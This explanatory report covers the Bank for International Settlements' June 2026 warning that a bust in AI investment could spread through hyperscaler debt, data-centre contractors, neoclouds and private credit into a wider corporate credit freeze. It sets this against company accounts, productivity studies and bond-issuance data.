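# How an AI investment bust could spread to credit markets: the BIS warning of June 2026

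## The BIS warning and the chain of events it describes

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), founded in 1930 and based in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. Its owners are 63 central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the People's Bank of China. The owners' countries together produce about 95% of world output. The BIS hosts meetings of central banks and provides them with financial services, and its economists publish research on money, credit and financial markets.

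In its Annual Economic Report, published on 28 June 2026, the BIS warned that the AI boom could turn into a bust if returns on AI investment disappoint, and that the damage could reach the credit markets on which companies with no connection to AI depend. Technology companies were spending heavily on data centres and chips, partly with borrowed money. The warning appears in the first of the report's three chapters, *Progress and peril* (2026).

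The report is not binding. General Manager Pablo Hernández de Cos presented it in the speech *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026), saying that it sets out "our perspectives on key developments and challenges facing policymakers". Committees that the BIS hosts, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, agree on standards for banks, and national authorities then have to put them into force. The chapter also carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the member central banks, which include the Federal Reserve.

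Chapter I names four "pressure points" in the world economy. Inflation could persist after the energy shock of spring 2026. AI investment may prove unsustainable. Financial vulnerabilities have grown, including expensive shares and opaque lending outside the banks. Public finances are weak, which leaves governments less room to cushion a recession. The accompanying press notice, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (BIS, 2026), says optimism about AI "may not last".

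The chapter describes AI as both a support for the world economy and a risk to it. The BIS credits AI spending, and the high share prices that went with it, with helping the world economy absorb the US tariffs of 2025, but that kind of support can give way. AI investment has its own heading, but most of the explanation of how AI could affect other companies' credit comes under the third pressure point, in a passage titled "Financial vulnerabilities as amplifiers". Amplifiers here are weaknesses that would make a downturn larger, whatever started it.

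### From disappointing returns to scarce credit

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. The five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they planned over a trillion dollars of AI-related capex for 2025 and 2026 combined. The BIS compares this with their free cash flow, the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capex.

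The chapter's remark that investment commitments are "outpacing earnings and the free cash flow" of the hyperscalers describes a shrinking margin, but does not by itself show that they depend on lenders. A hypothetical company that earns $100 billion in cash and spends $60 billion on data centres has free cash flow of $40 billion. Its capex exceeds its free cash flow, yet it has paid for every data centre out of its own income. Its free cash flow would fall below zero only if it spent more than $100 billion, and it would then have to run down savings, sell shares or borrow. The debt that some hyperscalers have issued is better evidence of dependence on lenders.

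A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays to borrow, above a near-riskless rate. If the near-riskless rate for five years is 4% and the company pays 5.5%, its spread is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points. The spread compensates lenders largely for the risk of default, which is failure to pay interest or principal when due. Bonds trade in a market, so anyone can follow their spreads. Private credit is harder to observe because funds and other non-bank lenders negotiate the loans directly with the borrower, most often a small or medium-sized company, and usually hold them until repayment.

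"Financial conditions" means how easy and cheap it is to raise money, judged from interest rates, credit spreads and share prices together. The BIS tracks them with a Goldman Sachs index, adjusted to exclude the contribution of central banks' policy rates. The adjusted index largely reflects investors' mood. By this measure, conditions eased throughout 2025 because enthusiasm for AI outweighed worry about trade policy.

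With these terms in hand, the chain runs as follows.

1. AI returns disappoint. The BIS suspects that hyperscalers are racing because each believes that only a few firms will end up with the market, which tempts all of them to commit too much. Company accounts and studies of productivity bear on this link.
2. Investors pull back their financing, and the boom becomes "a protracted investment bust". The evidence is mostly historical, from canals, railways, electrification and the dotcom years, with a BIS model of the investment race beside it.
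3. Suppliers lose revenue. The engineering, procurement and construction firms (EPC contractors) that build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets, and many borrowers along the supply chain "could struggle to replace lost revenue and service their debt". Debt records and contracts show who owes what, and on what terms a hyperscaler may leave a lease.
4. Shares fall and credit reprices. A lower valuation means a thinner cushion of assets over debts, so default becomes likelier and lenders ask for wider spreads, possibly from companies in other industries too. Market prices are the evidence here: in monthly US data since January 1997, spreads on corporate bonds tend to rise when shares fall.
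5. Lending tightens for firms outside AI. Private-credit funds under strain lend less to smaller companies, and banks and insurers with money in those funds may suffer as well. The evidence consists of loan records, and these are patchy.

The order is partly a simplification. Shares can fall before any supplier misses a payment, and that fall can itself frighten investors away from financing the next data centre. Later steps also reinforce earlier ones, since more expensive credit gives hyperscalers and their contractors another reason to stop building.

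An AI bust could also reach the wider economy while hardly touching credit. American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did a few decades ago, and they spend less when shares fall. US companies make up about 64% of the MSCI Global share index, so the losses would spread abroad. A recession could therefore follow an AI bust even if every sound company could still get a loan. The claim about credit is harder to establish because it requires the fourth and fifth links to hold as well as the first two.

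The BIS reports that some links in the chain have already occurred. AI firms have taken on more debt, the price of insuring some of that debt against default has risen "somewhat", and investors have asked for their money back from private lending funds open to the public, leading some funds to sell assets to pay them. The BIS presents the later links as possibilities. It says a repricing of risk "has the potential" to set off a "corporate credit freeze", in which even sound companies can hardly borrow. It concedes that large simultaneous falls in shares and corporate credit are rare, and names the 2008 crisis and March 2020 as the precedents.

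The chapter does not give a probability or date for this chain of events, or estimate what lenders would lose. It also does not define how far returns would have to fall short to count as a disappointment. The dollar figures from the investment-race model measure the AI sector's surplus after investment costs and debt service, not credit losses at banks and funds. Missing data may be part of the reason there is no loss estimate. The BIS calls the gaps in what authorities know about private credit a vulnerability in themselves, and anyone estimating the losses today would have to rely on assumptions for much of the missing data.

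### Higher interest rates as a second trigger

The BIS says higher interest rates could also trigger the same repricing, so the later steps in the chain could happen even if AI meets expectations.

War in Iran began on 28 February 2026, and in early March traffic stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. The closure cut the flow of crude oil by more than 10 million barrels a day, about 13% of normal world supply, compared with around 8% in the energy crises of the 1970s. The price of Brent crude rose by 67% to a peak of $120 a barrel in less than two weeks. Fertiliser and plastics prices rose by half. Global inflation rose by half a percentage point according to the chapter, and by a full point according to the speech Hernández de Cos gave on the day the chapter came out. Investors who had expected central banks to cut interest rates or hold them steady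 now expected increases in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada.

Higher interest rates hurt AI shares by reducing what future profits are worth today. At an interest rate of 4%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today; at 5% it is worth about $61, or 9% less. For $100 due in two years, the same increase reduces the value by only 2%. The share prices of the largest listed companies already imply earnings growth well above recent historical benchmarks, so much of their value lies in distant profits, which lose the most when rates rise. Higher rates affect borrowers more directly. New debt costs more, and the interest bill on existing private-credit loans rises too, because these loans commonly charge a margin over a market rate.

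The chain then continues from its fourth link, through thinner cushions and wider spreads to tighter lending. A data-centre project could therefore lose its financing while customers were still waiting for its computing power. The chapter's discussion of monetary policy implies another difference between the triggers, though the BIS does not spell it out for this case. A central bank can cut rates to soften an AI bust when inflation is low, but it has much less freedom to do so if it has just raised them to fight an oil shock.

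Events in the spring of 2026 partly tested this chain of events. World share prices fell by 9% between late February and the end of March, and credit spreads widened. Shares then recovered strongly, and spreads narrowed to levels that were low by historical standards. The inflation scare alone was evidently not enough to set off the full chain. But it tested the interest-rate channel only mildly, because expected inflation rose by more than short-term rates did, so the real cost of short-term borrowing fell. By the time the report appeared, oil had become much cheaper again and there were signs that the Strait might soon reopen permanently.

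The day after publication, Fortune (2026) wrote that the rate rises needed to contain energy inflation could be what "pops the AI-financed debt bubble". The corresponding passage in the chapter is milder, stating that tighter policy "could precipitate a sharp pullback in asset prices" after a long period of risk-taking.

The two triggers are partly linked. Data centres compete for electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, and the BIS notes that their demand is already pushing up electricity prices, which could affect inflation. Shortages of these inputs could also halt construction directly, and they encourage companies to sign long contracts that secure capacity years ahead. Companies with such contracts would lose more if demand for AI fell short.

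### From "moderate" risks to a pressure point

The BIS had sounded calmer six months earlier. Its *Quarterly Review, December 2025* (2025) reported "unease around stretched equity valuations", a concern about share prices. On 7 January 2026, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) examined the debt in *Financing the AI boom* and judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate".

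Spending on data centres and chip factories came to about 1% of US output, similar to the American shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dotcom years. Loans to AI-related firms made up only about 5% of the average private-credit fund's loans.

Yet the same few pages contain much of the later warning. Aldasoro and colleagues observed that private lenders charged AI companies about the same spread as other borrowers, while shareholders paid prices that implied exceptional profits. They argued that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the cash that AI would bring in. They also wrote that some financing structures might hide debt by moving it off company balance sheets, and that a fall in AI shares could spread to credit markets through this hidden debt.

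In March, a box in the BIS's quarterly review showed that credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, had become more expensive for hyperscalers, especially those with lower credit ratings. It also described how hyperscalers were raising money through separate companies set up to own data centres, often together with private-credit firms. By June, the BIS named AI investment as one of four pressure points.

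The January staff bulletin states that its views are those of its authors and do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS or its members, whereas the Annual Economic Report is the BIS's own publication. The two documents therefore do not show the BIS changing its view, and they share no scale on which "moderate" ranks below "pressure point". A reader could accept both, taking the bulletin as a judgement of how large the danger was and the report as a list of what deserves watching.

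The June chapter also measures investment booms differently from the January paper. The January paper compared booms by their size relative to the economy, and by that measure the AI boom looked ordinary. The June chapter plots each boom as a multiple of its starting level, and for AI it uses only the hyperscalers' capex, starting from 2023. Spending that grows fast from a low base looks modest on the first measure and steep on the second.

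However, some of the change between the January bulletin and the June chapter was real. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which came after the bulletin, supplied the interest-rate trigger. The chapter also added a discussion of the contractors and of the possibility that credit could freeze for companies in general.

Since the warning, the BIS has continued to present this outcome as a possibility. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech in Mumbai on 10 September, Hernández de Cos (2026) repeated the concern, from the investment race to the growing reliance on private credit, but added, "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead." BIS staff have also examined the debt more closely. On 27 October, in *Building AI on credit*, Eren (2026) reported that companies were financing a rising share of AI capex with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet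 arrangements.

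## Company accounts and productivity studies: could AI returns disappoint?

AI returns disappoint if investors earn less than they expected when they invested. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a stake in a data centre, expecting $12 a year, and receives $7. The data centre is profitable and its customers may be delighted with it, but buyers will now offer less than $100 for the stake, because that price was based on $12 a year. Lenders are owed only interest and repayment, so a company can repay them in full while its shareholders lose half their money. Disappointed shareholders are enough for the first link in the BIS's chain, but the later links also require lenders to lose money or fear that they will.

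### Falling prices and growing use

Returns can disappoint investors even if the technology succeeds, because competition can push prices down faster than use grows. If prices fall to a tenth of their earlier level and use grows fivefold, sellers' revenue halves.

AI prices are falling very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmark tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

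Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level, before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, the extra profit from being ahead lasts for months, but a data centre has to make money for years.

A chip can earn as much as before even after a 13-fold fall in the price of an answer, because better software lets it answer more questions. Its revenue stays the same if it answers 13 times as many and customers want them all. The owner loses if use grows more slowly than that, or if newer chips do the same work so cheaply that the old one cannot compete.

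Customers also move on to better models instead of buying the old performance more cheaply. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year even as any given capability became cheaper. Amazon's figures are consistent with this. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's October call with investors, reports that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models to companies, grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different sets of customers, but if the large companies' use grew in line with the total, they spent several times as much even though they paid roughly 60% less per token.

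In these figures, growth in use has more than offset price cuts. The same was true at Anthropic, the AI lab that develops the Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's stock-market filing that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

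### What the hyperscalers are spending

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the total capex of the five largest hyperscalers at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which together exceed the BIS's earlier figure of a trillion dollars for the two years. The 2026 spending would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before capex, for the first time. Their combined free cash flow would then be negative, which the BIS had not claimed.

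The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how far this has gone at the four largest spenders. The capex figures and annual plans below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The cash flow and cloud figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a review of the results in Yicai, a Chinese business news service.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, and growth in a year | Planned capex for 2026 |
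|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | −$33.5bn | $46.0bn, +39% | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $30.7bn, +103% | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn | $33.2bn, +48% | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | no comparable business | $135–145bn |

Together the four companies spent over $210 billion in three months, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow for the quarter was about minus $26 billion, although they do not all define it the same way. Over twelve months it was still positive, at $62 billion, but Fitzgerald calculates that it had been $209 billion a year before. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is compatible with these figures because it covers the calendar year and includes Oracle.

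Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 29% to $168 billion over twelve months, but capex grew so much faster that free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Data centres do not account for all of Alphabet's deficit, because it also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell to customers.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars between them. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P Global expects the BIS's five hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only around 2029.

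Negative free cash flow means that the investment now has to pay off on schedule, because the companies are covering less of the cost with money they already have. It is not evidence of a bad investment, since a landlord building a block of flats also spends for years before any rent comes in.

### What AI is earning

Cloud revenue is growing quickly and profitably. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, and Google Cloud's operating profit was 36% of its sales. Order backlogs, which are contracts that customers have signed but the company has yet to fulfil, stood at $578 billion for Amazon and $677 billion for Microsoft.

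Equipment lasts for years, so comparing a quarter's sales directly with a quarter's capex would be misleading. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If that split applied to all the capex of the three cloud companies, $175 billion in the quarter, and the buildings lasted 20 years, four quarters at that pace would add roughly $88 billion a year to depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out or going out of date. Over the past year the three companies' quarterly cloud sales rose by about $39 billion, equivalent to $157 billion a year. That is enough to cover the added depreciation and leave some money for electricity, staff, interest and profit.

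The answer depends heavily on how long the servers last. If they become uncompetitive after three years, the same spending adds about $164 billion a year in depreciation, more than the whole increase in sales. Investors who assume different server lifetimes can therefore draw different conclusions from the same accounts. The calculation overstates spending on AI, since some of Amazon's capex goes on warehouse robots and satellites, but it also overstates sales from AI, since part of the growth in cloud sales has little to do with it.

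Meta is harder to judge because its return on AI comes mostly through better-targeted advertising. Its revenue rose by 26% in a year, and its operating profit rose by about 11%, excluding a large legal charge.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets much bigger, but the increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to computing power bought at short notice, and also to $2 billion of non-cash charges related to matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%. Most of the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss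 was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, so the net loss is a poor measure of how the business performed.

Anthropic is therefore close to breaking even while growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, growing about fourfold a year. Its revenue grew twelvefold over the past year. But most of that revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by the token can cut their spending by using the models less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending OpenAI earns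 back.

Adding the labs' revenue to the hyperscalers' counts some money twice, because when Anthropic rents computing power from a cloud company, its cost is the cloud company's revenue. Over time, the whole sector can earn only what customers outside it pay for AI or for products that AI improves, such as advertising. Order backlogs can also overstate future revenue, because a contract with an AI lab is worth only as much as the lab will be able to pay.

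### Productivity in single tasks and in whole economies

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it is worth the money to them, and for businesses that depends largely on productivity. The BIS chapter compares studies of particular tasks with estimates for whole economies. The task studies, which cover work such as coding, consulting, writing and customer support, often find time savings of 20 to 50%. The economy-wide estimates are less than one percentage point of extra growth a year. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin published a month after the chapter, puts the median of such estimates at about half a percentage point a year of growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that is not explained by changes in labour and capital.

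Both sets of numbers can be right. If AI saves 30% of the time on certain tasks, those tasks make up 20% of all work, and half the people who do them use AI, then the economy saves 3% of its working time. If the change takes ten years, it adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, even though every user saves as much time as the task study found.

Other factors can also hold down the economy-wide figure. Time saved on one step is worth little if the next step is slow, and companies have to reorganise their work before they gain much. Aldasoro and colleagues point to the "productivity J-curve", the idea that the gains from a new technology show up late in the statistics because firms first spend time and money adapting to it. They add that the total gain depends on workers and capital moving to the firms that use AI best.

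*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity growth so far appeared small. The paper attributed a pickup in US productivity growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The researchers completed most of the analysis in June 2026.

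The evidence is also old by the standards of the field. Three of the five task studies in the BIS chapter appeared in 2023 or 2024 and tested models far weaker than today's. The four economy-wide estimates date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models can do longer and harder tasks, so gains could exceed the estimated "less than one point", and the BIS allows for much larger gains if AI automates research. But high benchmark scores do not fully carry over to performance in a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

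Half a point of extra growth a year would leave US output about 2.5% higher after five years. The economist Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that spending on data centres and the equipment inside them already runs at about 2.5% of US output, or $840 billion a year. AI companies would collect only part of the productivity gain, since much of it would go to their customers, to workers and to buyers of cheaper goods. At the median estimate, American productivity gains alone would hardly repay several years of spending at this rate within the working life of today's servers. Investors need sales abroad, revenue from consumers, or bigger gains than economists were estimating in 2024 and 2025. Bigger gains are plausible because the models have improved so much since then, but share prices already reflect expectations of very strong earnings growth.

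The BIS chapter also describes how AI returns might disappoint even if the technology is very capable. Automation shifts income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners of capital, who spend less of it. Eventually companies might find too few buyers to justify automating the next task, and investment would stall. The BIS bases this "demand bottleneck" on a long-run simulation and notes that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale.

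### How much AI building adds to US output

Estimates of how much AI investment itself supports the economy differ more than they should. The BIS chapter reports that, "by some estimates", AI-related investment contributed roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025. Furman finds that the data-centre boom has made US output only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

The BIS figure is a contribution to one year's growth, while Furman's is a difference in the level of output in the third quarter of 2026, after more than two years of unusually high spending. A one-point contribution to growth leaves output about 1% higher at the end of the year, if nothing offsets it. The gap between the two estimates is therefore a little wider than it first appears, because the BIS figure implies a 1% gain from a single year, while Furman's is a 0.3% gain from more than two.

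Most of the gap comes from imports. Gross domestic product counts what a country produces, so when an American company installs a server made in Asia, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import. Furman estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumes that 75% of this was imported, with a share of nearly 90% for computers and about 10% for construction. Subtracting those imports leaves 0.3% of GDP. Before the subtraction, his estimate is about as large as the BIS's. The BIS does not explain how the estimates it cites account for imports, though it says in the same passage that AI investment led to a sharp rise in imports.

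"AI-related investment" can include software and chip factories, which Furman leaves out. He also ran his figures through the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. In that model, the central bank raises interest rates in response to extra demand, which holds back housing and other investment. He stresses that this is only one model, and adds that the import share may be higher than he assumed, which would make the effect even smaller.

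Furman's figure is the better estimate of what a bust would do to American output, because an American company that cancels an order for an imported server cuts very little domestic production. Much of the loss would fall on the Asian economies that make the equipment. Including the household spending encouraged by the rise in share prices during the boom doubles his estimate to 0.6%. But none of these figures measures investors' returns, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever rents it.

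### Shortages as evidence of demand

Optimists about returns point out that companies cannot build fast enough to meet demand. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" almost as fast. He expects the cloud division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach a trillion dollars in yearly sales within five to ten years. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. It forecasts that Azure, its cloud business, will grow by 49 to 50% in the following quarter.

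Jassy has an interest in sounding confident, and his range for when sales will reach a trillion dollars is wide. Yearly sales of $184 billion, growing by 40% a year, would reach about $360 billion after two years. Reaching a trillion would then take another three years at about 40% growth, or eight years at about 14%. At today's level of investment, those two paths would give shareholders very different returns.

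Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of a shortage, because they come from a buyer. The company says that computing power under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, and it kept buying even though this pushed it into an operating loss. Investors can conclude that demand exceeds supply at today's prices, but they can infer much less about demand in 2029, when much more capacity will be running.

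The BIS reaches the opposite conclusion to the optimists. It calls the shortages temporary and argues that they could worsen over-investment by prompting companies to sign long contracts.

Shortages also raise the cost of what companies are building now. Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips, had risen. Aldasoro and colleagues noted that AI firms have invested far more than the semiconductor producers that supply them, which has helped push up input prices. A company that equips a data centre at the height of a shortage has to recover that cost while competing with rivals that bought later and paid less.

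Anthropic, for example, faces this trade-off. Replacing short-term computing power with long-term capacity would lower its costs, and most of the roughly $895 billion it has committed to spend is for computing and infrastructure. The company will have saved a great deal of money if its revenue keeps growing, but if growth continues to slow, it will owe payments for capacity it ordered when computing power was scarce.

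## Debt and contract records: who could default if data-centre spending fell

Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, which other companies expect to receive. Some of them have borrowed against such commitments, so their lenders also depend on the payments. If data-centre spending fell, the risk to each company would depend on how much it owes and whether it makes its money from running data centres or building them.

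The payments usually pass through several companies. A business pays an AI lab for tokens. The lab rents computing power from a hyperscaler, or from a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. The cloud company buys the chips from a chip maker such as Nvidia and often rents the building from a developer. The developer borrows to build it and pays an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractor to do the work. Bondholders, banks, insurers and private-credit funds finance these companies.

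The table lists the groups roughly from the most to the least able to survive a cut in building.

| Group | Main income | What it owes | If hyperscalers build less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Cloud services, software, advertising | Bonds, leases, purchase contracts | They save cash, but still owe what they have signed for |
| Chip makers | Chip sales | Bonds, guarantees for customers | Sales fall, and so do their stakes in customers |
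| Developers with a strong tenant | Rent | Construction loans, project bonds | Rent continues unless the tenant can leave |
| AI labs | Customers and new investors | Multi-year purchases of computing power | Investors may withdraw, though computing power may get cheaper |
| Neoclouds | A few large customers | Loans backed by chips and contracts | Existing contracts still pay, but renewals are doubtful |
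| EPC contractors | Construction work | Company debt | New orders dry up |

An individual company's risk can differ greatly from its place in this order. A contractor with no debt can shrink and survive, while a developer whose only tenant leaves may fail before any contractor does. The evidence is much better for the top of the table than for the bottom, because the largest companies publish detailed accounts.

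### Bond sales in 2025 and 2026

AI firms raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to OECD figures cited by Aldasoro and colleagues. AI firms' share of all bonds sold by non-financial companies rose from just under 4% to about 8%.

Borrowing sped up again in 2026. The three counts below differ because they cover different borrowers and kinds of debt. The first two come from Bloomberg data, as reported in 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高!* (2026) and 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. The third comes from the US Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026, as summarised for Fortune in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

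| Reported by | What the count covers | Earlier figure | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 金融界 | Hyperscalers' bonds | $108bn in all of 2025 | nearly $220bn by mid-August |
| 董 | Debt of large cloud companies and data-centre developers | less than a sixth as much by the same date in 2025 | nearly $368bn by late October |
| Lichtenberg | Debt tied to advanced computing | $130bn in all of 2023 | over $680bn by October |

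These totals overlap, so adding them would count many bonds twice. The Federal Reserve's definition is also much broader than the OECD's, and gave a total of $130 billion for 2023 against the OECD's $79 billion. Comparing the Federal Reserve's $680 billion with the OECD's $243 billion would therefore exaggerate the growth. By the Federal Reserve's measure, issuance in roughly the first ten months of 2026 was about five times the total for 2023.

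Even the broadest count of AI-related debt is incomplete. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve included public bonds and bonds sold to large institutions under US Rule 144A, but excluded another class of private placement. Loans from private-credit funds are also hard to count.

AI has become a large part of the market for investment-grade corporate bonds, which are rated as having a low risk of default. The Federal Reserve found that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds sold by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. 董 reports that Amazon was the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of the year, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

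### How much debt the hyperscalers can carry

Much of this debt is owed by companies that could easily repay it. According to Lichtenberg, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects the balance-sheet debt of the seven largest AI firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) to exceed $800 billion before the end of 2026.

Adding capex back to free cash flow in the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gives a combined operating cash flow of roughly $180 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $720 billion a year. The seven firms' total debt is only a little more than that annual figure. Assuming an average interest rate of 5%, interest on the debt would be about $40 billion a year, less than 6% of the four companies' operating cash flow.

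The hyperscalers also have time to repay their recent debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a box in the March quarterly review, reports that most of the bonds they sold in 2025 run for more than five years. A company with bonds due in 2035 does not need to refinance them during a panic in 2027.

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, similarly argues that the established businesses of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for their AI spending, so the companies do not need constant outside funding to stay solvent. The point about solvency still holds. But Goswami also wrote in July that Alphabet and Meta were financing their AI infrastructure entirely from operating cash flow, and their accounts no longer support this. Both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and both now sell large amounts of bonds.

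A hyperscaler under pressure could stop buying back shares and stop building data centres. If Amazon had halved its capital spending in the third quarter and nothing else had changed, its free cash flow would have been about $6 billion instead of minus $33.5 billion. Such a cut would make Amazon's bonds safer, at least in the short run, but it might bankrupt a supplier.

The five hyperscalers differ in financial strength, and this argument applies best to those with the largest profits outside AI. It covers only their ability to pay lenders, not their shareholders' returns.

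### Contractors and neoclouds

When a hyperscaler cuts capital spending, it saves cash, but its engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractors lose revenue. The BIS singled out these contractors' weak balance sheets, which leave them little room to absorb the loss.

Construction companies tend to have small profit margins, so a moderate fall in orders can eliminate their profit. A hypothetical contractor with revenue of $10 billion, costs of $9.5 billion and debt of $3 billion at 7% has an operating profit of $0.5 billion, which is 2.4 times its interest of $0.21 billion. Then revenue falls by 30%, to $7 billion. The contractor lays off workers and cancels orders for materials, but it still has to pay for offices, equipment and long-term staff, so its costs fall by only 25%, to about $7.1 billion. It now has an operating loss of over $0.1 billion and can't pay interest from its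 earnings.

Contracts make the problem worse for companies that depend on new orders, such as building contractors. A hyperscaler that has signed a lease or ordered chips generally has to pay, so the easiest spending to cut is on buildings not yet ordered. Contractors with unfinished projects would have some protection, since a half-built data centre is worth little, which gives the customer a reason to complete it.

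The reasoning about contractors is sound, but the BIS publishes little that would show how weak they are, so the size of the problem is unknown. Its graph of new long-term debt combines 43 "infrastructure providers" from around the world, including power companies, engineering and construction firms, makers of networking and cooling equipment, and neoclouds. The graph does not show how much of the group's borrowing belongs to contractors, and the chapter does not report their profit margins or interest costs separately.

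Neoclouds are better documented. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips to companies including Meta, has a speculative-grade credit rating, meaning that rating agencies see a substantial risk of default. Yet on 31 March 2026 it announced an $8.5 billion loan facility that Moody's rated A3, well within investment grade. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *The Price of the Seat* that the interest rate on the loan's floating-rate portion was 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark for short-term lending.

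The loan is rated higher than CoreWeave itself because the lenders have a claim on specific computing equipment and on one customer's contract. That customer's payments can repay the lenders even when the rest of CoreWeave is doing badly. But if the customer stops paying, the lenders are left with used chips, which they would probably be selling while other owners were selling too.

None of CoreWeave's debt runs past 2032, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so the company has to repay or replace all of it within about six years, which could quickly become difficult. 董 reports that investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily in October 2026 over its growing debts, and that the sell-off affected other parts of the credit market. CoreWeave had not defaulted, and hyperscalers were still increasing their spending.

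### Circular financing: Nvidia and OpenAI

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which commits to buy the supplier's products. According to Goswami, Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling new data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at the time that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia".

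On those terms, Nvidia pays cash for shares in OpenAI, which spends most of the cash on data centres that use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records the chip sales as revenue. The transactions are real, because the chips exist and OpenAI can sell what they produce. But Nvidia's sales are higher than they would be if OpenAI had to raise all the money elsewhere, and investors may mistake rising sales for a sign of independent demand.

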